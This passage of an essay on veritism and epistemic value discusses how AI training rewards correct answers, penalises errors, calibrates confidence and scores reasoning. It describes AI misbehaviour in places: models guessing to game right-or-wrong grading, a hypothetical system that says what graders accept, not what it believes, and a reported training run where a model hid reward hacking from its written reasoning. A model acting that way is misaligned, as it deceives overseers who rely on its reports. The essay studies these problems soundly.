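Hu's own solution is to give fundamental value to the true belief as a whole. Truth and significance together make the belief valuable, though neither is valuable by itself. One might object that a belief's value for its own sake can't depend on its relation to our questions. But final value can depend on something outside the thing itself, as with Princess Diana's dress, and Hu points out that a belief's truth is also a relation, between the belief and the world.

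Hu can consistently say that significance affects the value of a true belief, but this view allows too much. Hu leaves open that another property might have the same effect. Suppose a true belief is more valuable the better justified it is. Knowledge would then be better than a lucky guess, which would easily solve the swamping problem. The view would still count as veritism by Hu's definition, because only true beliefs would have fundamental value, but it would be hard to distinguish from the view that knowledge is the fundamental good. Veritists therefore need a reason why significance, but not justification, can affect the value of a true belief.

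Veritists could say that significance belongs to the question and not to the way a person answers it. It determines what she is trying to be right about, and she gets no credit for the importance of a question she gets wrong. In the weighted sum, the weight multiplies accuracy rather than being added to it, so significance can't make up for a lack of accuracy. A separate good, such as justification on Madison's view, would need its own term, which could give the demon's careful victim some credit for her false belief in the fox. This seems a fair way to distinguish a weight from a second good, but veritists still have to say where the weights come from.

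### Where do the weights come from?

Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm follow Hume in looking to human psychology. People are curious about some things and not others, and they broadly agree about which questions are profound. The philosopher Philip Kitcher adds that we tolerate differences in curiosity up to a point, but find something wrong with people who obsess about trifles or take no interest in anything. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm do not think that someone who cared deeply about the number of visitors to the Hume memorial would be making a mistake, although we would struggle to make sense of her. *Perspectives, Questions, and Epistemic Value* (2020) also makes the relevance of questions depend on the inquirer's perspective, which includes her social role and background assumptions as well as her interests.

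On these accounts, facts about people determine how much weight each truth gets, so the veritist doesn't need a second epistemic value. But if everyone lost interest in the universe, the truth about its expansion would be worth no more than the truth about the twelfth item on the menu. Anyone who thinks such a society would be missing something needs another source for the weights.

Sergei Levin suggests in *Intellectually Virtuous Inquirer and the Practical Value of Truth* that deep truths are more valuable than trivial ones because they usually help people more, even if only indirectly. A sailor who knows that magic doesn't work, for example, won't buy a charm to tame the tides. This is a good reason to fund physics rather than the measuring of sand. But Pritchard replies that if truth matters only because it is useful, a person who loves it for its own sake makes the same mistake as a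 miser who loves money. Usefulness also can't explain why we would choose a deep truth we knew was useless.

The weights might also come from the structure of the world. Suppose we call something "hydrium" if it is hydrogen up to the start of 2016 or helium after that. Someone who now believes that a helium atom is hydrium is right, but it seems better to believe that it is helium, perhaps because helium is a real kind and hydrium is not. Significance would then not depend on what anyone cares about. But both beliefs are true, so a veritist would have to explain why matching the world's structure is part of getting the truth and not a further epistemic good.

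### What would a virtuous inquirer want?

Pritchard thinks a precise account of the weights is out of reach. He proposes to start with an intellectually virtuous inquirer and work out from her goals what is fundamentally good. She loves truth for its own sake, which for Pritchard includes wanting "a rich grasp of the nature of things". She therefore opens the first door *because* she cares about truth. Pritchard thinks deep truths usually lead to further truths but need not, so that isn't her reason. In *Truth as a Fundamental Value*, he also denies that the value of truth has to override practical, ethical or aesthetic considerations.

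Levin supports his charge of circularity by imagining an inquirer who collects trivial truths but has every other intellectual virtue. We would not call her fully virtuous, so intellectual virtue already includes the preference for deep truths that was supposed to explain why they are better.

Pritchard replies that he isn't defining the virtuous inquirer by this preference. We already have some idea of what a good inquirer wants, and critics of veritism rely on it when they say that she would open the first door. This is a good answer if the inquirer is only a guide to which truths are better, just as a diner can learn which dishes are good from a chef's order without thinking that the order makes them good. But Pritchard also wants to understand the fundamental good in terms of the inquirer's goals. If the deep truth is better only because she prefers it, we still don't know why a love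 of *truth* would make her prefer it.

Greco objects that the virtuous inquirer supports pluralism. If her goals determine what is fundamental, and she also loves knowledge, understanding, wisdom and reasonable belief for their own sake, then these goods are fundamental too. Pritchard again answers that she wants knowledge and understanding because she cares about truth, but a rich grasp of the nature of things sounds much like understanding. Greco allows that the virtuous inquirer might solve the problem of trivial truths. But if she does so by preferring truths that help her understand, a pluralist can give the same solution.

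### Giving more weight to questions that explain

In *Good Questions*, Pérez Carballo (2018) proposes a formal way to favour such truths. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have an 80 percent chance of landing heads, and it lands heads in four of five tosses. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is biased rises to about 0.72. Suppose the probability that the coin was minted five days ago is also 0.72. Someone with these credences expects a Brier penalty of 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20, on each question. Learning either answer would reduce that penalty to zero, so she expects the same gain in accuracy from each. Yet the question about bias seems better, because its answer could help explain why there were so many heads.

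Pérez Carballo therefore gives more weight to accuracy about a proposition the more it would help to explain something. His rough measure of this is stability, which is higher the less easily the thing could have failed to happen if the proposition were true. For example, a lecturer finds that what she took for a pile of student papers on her desk is all copies of a colleague's article. Perhaps the whole department printed the article just before she printed the student papers, and she picked up the wrong pile. Or perhaps the colleague got into her office and swapped the papers. Even if the two stories are equally likely, the second is a better explanation, because in the first a few seconds' difference at the printer would have changed the result.

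Let *s* be the proportion of relevant changes in circumstances that would have left the result the same, if the proposition were true. A weight of 1 + *s* gives explanatory propositions more weight, as Pérez Carballo intends. (The paper's formula uses 1/(1 + *s*), which gives them less.) If *s* is 0.5 for the coin's bias and 0 for its date, the weights are 1.5 and 1. The expected gains become about 0.30 and 0.20, so the question about bias is now better.

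Weights of this kind do not reward exaggeration, because multiplying a Brier penalty by a fixed positive number doesn't change which report makes it lowest. This holds only if the weight doesn't depend on which answer turns out to be true. Suppose a penalty counts three times as much when a drug works as when it doesn't, because a cure would be more exciting. Someone who thinks the chances are even would then do best to report a 0.75 probability that the drug works.

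Pérez Carballo presents the proposal as going beyond accuracy, but a veritist could still adopt it, since every term in the sum measures accuracy and explanation affects only the weights. She would then have to say why explanatory questions deserve more weight. If she says that explanation is epistemically good in itself, she has accepted a second fundamental good. If she says that people want explanations, the weights depend on interests again. Pérez Carballo's weights already depend on what one is trying to explain. For example, if the puzzle were why the coin is so shiny, its date would deserve the extra weight.

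The weights also can't replace understanding. They give a person a reason to find out whether the coin is biased, but once she is certain of the right answer, her score is the same whether or not she understands how that answer relates to the four heads.

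## What do AI systems learn when only correct answers are rewarded?

A company can turn something like veritism into a training signal by giving an AI system one point for each correct answer and nothing for anything else. Developers do roughly this when they train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on problems with known answers. The model produces many answers, a program compares each with the answer key, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. This kind of reward, called an outcome reward, scores the final answer and not the reasoning, so it would give equal points to the student who understands gases and the one who memorised the longer textbook. A more basic problem is that counting correct answers is a poor way to value truth.

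### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Some hallucinations come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Unlike spelling, birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case where the text contains no errors, if 20 percent of the birthdays in it appear only once, a model with no further training should still get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

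Later training ought to remove these mistakes, but right-or-wrong grading works against that. If a model has probability p of being correct, answering earns it on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore pays whenever p is above zero. Even a date picked at random has one chance in 365 of earning a point. Students guess in exams for the same reason.

The tests that companies use to compare models have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A company that chooses models by their scores on these tests will tend to prefer the ones that guess.

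A later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much this can matter. It compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on 4,326 questions about obscure facts. The last three columns below work out their points per 100 questions if each wrong answer costs 0, 1 or 3 points:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
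|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

The o4-mini model scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors. Its higher score did not reflect greater knowledge. When the researchers instructed both models to guess if unsure, since only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8 percent right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2 percent.

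Few veritists would recognise this scoring as theirs, because it ignores the second of William James's two aims, avoiding error.

### What should a wrong answer cost?

Suppose instead that a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses three. A model with probability p of being correct then expects

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

from answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. At 80 percent it gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and at 60 percent it loses 0.6. In general, a penalty of L makes answering worthwhile above a probability of L/(1 + L), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

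This is the earlier calculation of when a person should believe something, with the penalty in place of the badness of a false belief. The penalty therefore sets the balance between gaining truth and avoiding error, which veritism alone doesn't settle. For an AI system, it seems reasonable to set the penalty according to the practical stakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

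Public statements of aims for AI don't settle how to weigh giving correct answers against avoiding wrong ones. A US executive order of July 2025 made "truth-seeking" one of its two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy, under which models should prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he would build a "truth-seeking" AI that tried to understand the nature of the universe, which suggests a broader aim than giving correct answers. OpenAI's published specification for its models, in the December 2025 version that Kalai and colleagues cite, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty for wrong answers fits that ranking, so a model could follow it by answering whenever it is more than 1 percent confident, or only when it is more than 99 percent confident. *Architecting Trust in Artificial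 Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a research paper by Google researchers and not a company policy, defines an AI system's epistemic goals more broadly, as those related to knowledge, understanding and truth.

A test can vary the stakes by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than they would have scored by always replying "I don't know".

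Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They gave eleven leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined fewer than 1 percent of the questions and got more than 10 percent wrong. With a penalty of 100 and one point for each correct answer, a model that answers everything and is right 90 percent of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question. The different questions may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since it is easier to notice that you have never heard of an obscure person than that you have made a mistake in a calculation. Both studies suggest that telling a model about the penalty for errors does not undo the habits it learned when errors were not penalized.

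### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the training itself. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost always answered and was wrong about 15 percent of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it was wrong less than 2 percent of the time. It declined to answer 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones.

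With a penalty of 10, the model eventually learned to decline selectively. Partway through training, it was declining 97 percent of the easy puzzles, but by the end it declined only about 10 percent of them, while still declining nearly all the hard ones.

The researchers then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult problems from mathematics competitions. The first columns below give results for three of the penalties they used, and the last three again work out points per 100 questions:

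| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Errors cost 0 | Errors cost 3 | Errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6 | 54.4 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 87.6 | 68.9 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 54.6 | 35.4 |

A penalty of 1 seems worthwhile, since it nearly halves the errors and loses only one correct answer per hundred questions. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removes another 3.5 errors per hundred questions but loses almost 25 correct answers. A different model comes first in each of the last three columns, so we can't say which is best at seeking the truth without first deciding how bad an error is.

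Training with a high penalty for wrong answers can also fail. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained the puzzle model with a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether, even though the reward still favoured careful answers. With that penalty, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above about 95 percent, and the model trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99 percent of the time when it answered. That model would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle even with a penalty of 20, whereas a model that never answers earns zero.

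Training one model for every level of risk also proved hard. When the researchers varied the penalty from problem to problem and stated it each time, the share of problems the model declined changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. The researchers suggest that the changing penalty partly acted as noise during training.

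### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that reported how likely it was to be right would let each user choose a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this by subtracting a Brier penalty, the proper scoring rule described earlier, from the point for a correct answer. If the model gives an answer with confidence q, its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and

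−q² if it is wrong.

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (p − q)². The second term is zero when the stated confidence is accurate, and the first grows with the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose a model can give one answer that is 60 percent likely to be right or another that is 30 percent likely. With accurate confidence, the average reward is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. If the model claimed to be certain of the first, its average reward would be only 0.20. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and report its real probability.

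The reward needs both parts because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only accurate confidence, could encourage this.

Not every proper scoring rule works, either. The logarithmic score penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An answer that is 50 percent likely to be right, given with 50 percent confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds the one point awarded for a correct answer.

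The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, one with the usual reward for correctness and the other with the combined reward. The tasks were math problems and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. In training, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

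They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, if a model gives a set of answers with 90 percent confidence and 60 percent of them are right, the gap for those answers is 0.30.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
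| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six other sets of questions, after training on HotpotQA | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The combined reward made the model's confidence much more accurate, with almost no loss of correct answers. On the six unfamiliar sets of questions, the original model had a calibration error of 0.40, and rewarding only correctness increased it.

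The comparison is slightly unfair, because the version trained only for correctness never practised stating its confidence. Asking that version to think about its uncertainty hardly helped, leaving its calibration error on HotpotQA at 0.34. When the researchers trained a second model to judge its answers, the error fell to 0.07. Scoring the confidence therefore seems to matter more than having the same model give both the answer and the confidence.

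For a veritist, this reward adds no new kind of good, because "This answer is 60 percent likely to be right" is one more claim that can be more or less accurate, and the Brier penalty scores that accuracy. But a model can report its confidence accurately without knowing the answers. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that was wrong about everything and always reported zero confidence would have no calibration error.

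In a revised version of their paper, Mohamadi and colleagues compare the two approaches on the mathematics problems. Their method did as well as a method like the Damani team's when there was no penalty for errors, and better when errors were penalized. Someone who knows the stakes in advance may therefore do better to train a system for them. Stated confidence is more useful when one system serves people with different stakes, such as a patient and a quiz player.

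### True answers and honest answers

All these rewards require someone to know the correct answer. But people most need an AI system's help with questions whose answers they can't check, and on those it matters whether the system is honest. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the system believes. An honest system can therefore say something false by mistake, and a dishonest one can say something true, for instance if it tells people what they expect to hear and they happen to be right.

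In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that rewarding an AI system for true answers cannot guarantee that it will be honest. Their proof covers all training that relies on feedback and depends only on how the system behaves, even if all the feedback is correct.

The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't directly reward answers about it. They can only reward answers they can check and hope that the system's answers to other questions will reveal as much.

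Two very different systems could do equally well in training. One reports its own best estimate of the weather, while the other predicts which answer the developers would judge to be true and gives that. As long as the developers judge correctly, the two systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. But suppose, to adapt another of the paper's examples, that the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers don't notice. Both systems can infer from the other measurements that a gale is blowing. The first reports the gale, but the second reports no wind because the developers would mark that as correct.

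The theorem shows only that this sort of training can't rule out the second system, not that the second system is likely. It also assumes that training does not favour one equally capable system over another. The theorem might not apply if developers examine what happens inside a system, or if training tends to favour honest systems for some other reason. Experiments are needed to find out how often real training produces something like the second system.

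The problem remains when training penalizes errors or rewards accurate confidence. The reward that Damani's team used is highest when a model's confidence matches the probability that the grader will accept its answer. If the grader wrongly judges that there is no wind, a model can earn the full reward by being confident that there is none. Mohamadi and colleagues use "honesty" in their title to mean declining to answer when an error is likely. Their reward depends only on whether an answer matches the key, not on what the model believes.

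The example of the jammed gauge also shows that veritism, as an objective for a machine, is ambiguous about whose beliefs count. The dishonest weather system might have perfectly accurate beliefs about both the wind and the developers. In that case, it succeeds if the goal is for the system itself to believe truths, and fails only if the goal is for the people who ask it questions to believe them. Veritists can easily explain why honesty matters for the second goal, but developers would have to specify that this is the goal they mean.

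### A system designed to explain

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would try to explain the world rather than please anyone. Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it. Most companies are building agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. Scientist AI would only answer questions and would have no goals in the world, which its designers hope would remove its reasons to deceive people or seek power. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, it could answer as if it did not exist or could not affect events.

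The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses them to give the probability that an answer is true. The approach is Bayesian, which means that the system would not settle on one favourite theory but average over many, giving more weight to those that the data support:

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory given the data × probability of the answer given the theory).

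Suppose that, based on the data, there is a 70 percent chance that water released from a dam causes a river's floods and a 30 percent chance that heavy rain does. The dam will release water tomorrow, but the forecast is dry. If a flood tomorrow is 90 percent likely under the first theory and 10 percent likely under the second, the system should estimate the chance of a flood at 66 percent (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate it at 90 percent.

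A probability like this could also serve as a safety check on other AI systems. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of various harms and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit. People would have to choose that limit, much as they have to choose the penalty for a wrong answer.

This objective mostly rewards accuracy. The final probabilities should be correct given the data, and a theory gains weight by predicting the data well. The objective calls for explanation because the probabilities must depend on theories. People could also ask the system to justify each step of an argument, as scientists do when they review one another's work. But a system that gave 66 percent for the flood without any theory of floods would be just as accurate about tomorrow. Bengio and colleagues say they want the system to reach the best possible understanding of its data. A veritist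 can agree with the design while valuing that understanding only for the accurate answers it makes possible.

The theories might also help with honesty. Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply to Scientist AI even though it is not an agent. Its designers would therefore need a way to favour an honest system over an equally accurate one that says what people would accept. The designers expect the system's prior, the plausibility it gives to theories before seeing any data, to favour theories with no hidden agenda. If that works, the prior would provide the preference for honesty that rewarding correct answers cannot guarantee. Being able to read the theories would also help, provided the system really uses them to reach its answers and has not just learned to present them because people find them convincing.

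## What changes when AI is also rewarded for reasons and understanding?

Suppose that in a word problem, someone buys three bags of four apples and eats two of the apples. A language model writes "3 + 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10". The final answer is right, so an outcome reward gives this solution full marks. A process reward also scores the steps and would mark down the first one.

### Right answers from wrong steps

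Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on school problems of this kind. One model learned from those of its own solutions that ended in the right answer. Another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written. For each problem a model made 96 attempts, and the researchers picked one either by majority vote or with a separate scoring model. Human annotators then looked for faulty steps in solutions whose final answer was right:

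| Model learned from | Choice among attempts | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own correct answers | Scoring model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scoring model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers but very different amounts of bad reasoning. The reasoning figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure, for example, would be 7.9 percent if two annotators had to agree that a step was wrong, and 31.7 percent if one was enough.

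Although the scoring model had learned only from whether final answers were right, its scores agreed better with people's judgments of individual steps than with the final-answer labels. When the researchers trained a model to get high scores from it, instead of training directly on right answers, faulty reasoning fell to 5.5 percent. A model can therefore learn something about reasons from information about answers, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the problems they studied.

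The researchers looked for bad reasoning only behind right answers, so their question was close to the swamping problem, which concerns what justification adds to a belief that is already true. They had two reasons to care about bad steps. Someone with an answer key can throw out wrong answers but will miss bad steps that end in a right one, and a pupil who reads "3 + 4 = 12" along the way may learn something false.

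A veritist can accept both reasons, because each step is a claim and a faulty step is usually a false one. A well-reasoned solution therefore contains more truth than a badly reasoned one, which is what Pritchard said about knowledge. The swamping problem is about cases where the truths are the same and only the support differs. Suppose the model had written "3 × 4 = 12. Seven is a prime number. So ten apples are left." Nothing here is false, but the second sentence is irrelevant and the subtraction is missing. Even the process measure in this study mostly counted truths. The annotators looked for steps that were incorrect or that made the right solution unreachable, so they might well have passed the sentence about seven.

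### Training a model to write proofs

Proofs are a better test, because a problem that begins "Prove that" states its conclusion, and in a competition everyone knows that the conclusion is true. Any model could therefore earn a reward for true conclusions by copying the question.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model for such problems. The paper notes that a model can reach a right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors. Mathematicians first scored sample proofs 1, 0.5 or 0, and a second language model, the verifier, learned to predict these scores. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians'.

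This reward still had the fault it was meant to fix, because the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the low score it deserved while citing mistakes that were not in it. So the researchers had experts grade the verifier's criticisms, and trained another model to check whether the alleged mistakes were real. Once the reward included this check, the average quality of the criticisms, as judged by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same.

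So the verdicts were no more accurate, but the reasons for them were better. A veritist can still explain why this was an improvement. A criticism such as "The third line divides by zero" is itself true or false, so the better criticisms contained more truth. They were also useful, because the model that wrote the proofs relied on criticism to repair its work, and if a criticism had described an imaginary mistake, the model would have fixed the wrong line.

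The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assessment) × (quality of its self-criticism).

A perfect proof earns a reward of 1 if the model correctly rates it perfect. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly describes its flaws, and nothing if the model rates it perfect. Before this training, the model tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. Afterwards, with many rounds of checking and revision, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

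This is strong evidence that developers can reward reasoning directly, at least in mathematics, but weaker evidence that good reasoning is valuable for its own sake. DeepSeek wanted a model that could handle open problems, where nobody knows the answer and a sound proof is the way to find it. Any veritist could give this reason for rewarding proofs, and it resembles Goldman and Olsson's appeal to the true beliefs that a reliable method will bring later.

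### The price of being easy to check

A sound proof can still be unreadable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI solely to get school problems right. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers stayed correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

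The researchers then tried a game with three roles. A "helpful" prover tries to write correct solutions that convince a much smaller verifier, a "sneaky" prover tries to write wrong solutions that convince it, and the verifier learns to tell them apart. Over several rounds, people also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. But the helpful prover solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with about 80 percent for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

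Someone who cares only about truth might still accept the second model's lower accuracy. Suppose people have to take the first model's answers on trust but can spot every mistake the second one makes. Out of 100 questions, they get 80 truths and 20 errors from the first model, and 60 truths and no errors from the second. If each truth earns one point and each error loses L points, the first model scores 80 − 20L and the second scores 60, so the second is better whenever an error counts for more than a truth. Real checkers miss some mistakes, which would raise that threshold. The choice between the models, like the choice of a penalty for wrong answers, still depends on how much avoiding error matters relative to gaining truth.

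The legibility tax may also be avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution, without changing the answer, so that a small verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0 percent of the test problems right and the translator 56.9 percent. A single model trained in a game like Kirchner's got 22.3 percent, though Kim and Lee say it may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

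*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests how much a strong model's reasoning helps a weak one. Two small models received increasingly long openings of reasoning written by 12 larger models, and the study recorded how often the small models then found the answer. The more accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness, so being right and being easy to follow are evidently different skills. One model can have both, since Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

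In Kim and Lee's solution, the translator's proof may have little to do with how the solver found its answer. The solver would then be like Ingrid, who had good evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous but believed it because of a black cat, so her belief was not justified. This hardly matters to someone reading the proof, who can base her own belief on it, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing.

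### A penalty on what the model admits

In October 2026 Google described an accident that shows how a model's written reasoning can come apart from what it does. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain, a penalty for taking shortcuts was meant to apply to a model's work, but in one training run it also applied to the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task, often called reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run:

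- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in its actual solutions became 26 percent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

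This was one small run, and nobody was trying to reward good reasons, but the mechanism should worry anyone who is. If a reward depends on how reasoning looks, a model can earn it by changing its reasoning or by changing only what it writes down, and the second is often easier. DeepSeek's approach is safer in this respect because its checks test whether a criticism or a step in a proof is correct, rather than whether it looks respectable. Even so, a correct proof may not show how the model found it. This is awkward for a pluralist who thinks a belief is better when it is held for good reasons, because no reward in these studies directly measures whether it is.

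### Predicting orbits without learning about gravity

Understanding is harder to reward than reasons, because a model can seem to have it by predicting well. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions accurately in the seventeenth century from geometrical patterns, such as the fact that each orbit is an ellipse. He could not explain the patterns. Isaac Newton later derived them from laws of motion and gravity, including the law that the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

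F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. Anyone who understands this can answer questions Kepler never asked. If a planet were twice as far from its sun, for example, the force on it would be a quarter as strong.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the simulated paths of planets in many solar systems. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law from the orbits should have needed only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly, but this one got them badly wrong. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted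 its predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different groups of solar systems.

The test is based on inductive bias, the way a learner tends to go beyond the examples it has seen. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, so the rule a learner picks shows what it was already assuming. In the board game Othello, for instance, two sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A model that keeps track of the board should treat those sequences alike and distinguish sequences that lead to different positions. The models in the study instead tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves, which was all the information they had needed to predict legal moves.

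The orbit model resembles the student who memorised the physics textbook. A veritist can say that it just lacks more truth, the truth about forces, and in this experiment that is correct. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on their test were better at learning new tasks that depended on the same underlying facts. Understanding therefore leads to more right answers when the questions are new enough. A developer who wanted a model to understand could keep a veritist reward and use newer questions.

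*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to this experiment, points out that earlier "AI physicist" programs both predicted accurately and recovered laws because their designers built in stronger assumptions than a transformer has. It names three assumptions that the orbit model needed, including spatial smoothness and spatial stability. The model lacked smoothness because it treated positions as separate categories, rather like words, so it had to learn from scratch which ones were close together, and it never fully did.

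If this diagnosis is right, training on predictions could still lead a model to physical laws. But the reward for accurate predictions did not favour those laws. Kepler's patterns and Newton's laws predict the same orbits, so they earn the same reward, and the model's built-in assumptions determine which it finds.

Asking a model to explain itself would not settle whether it understands. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models speed up programs and tune the settings of learning systems, explaining each choice. An explanation counted as correct if the mechanism it gave matched the measured changes. The models' actions did better than their explanations by 31 percentage points where the causes were hard to observe, but their explanations did better by 30 points where the causes were easy to observe. The explanations were equally fluent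 in both cases, so a reward for explanations that sound right would have missed the difference. The study covers only two domains, and the uncertainty is large.

### What mathematicians wanted once they had the proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with AI solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) notes that the AI had solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given, but describes the day of the release as one "we will never forget". Some of the proofs came with a version that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify line by line. If mathematicians wanted only truth, a checked proof should have satisfied them.

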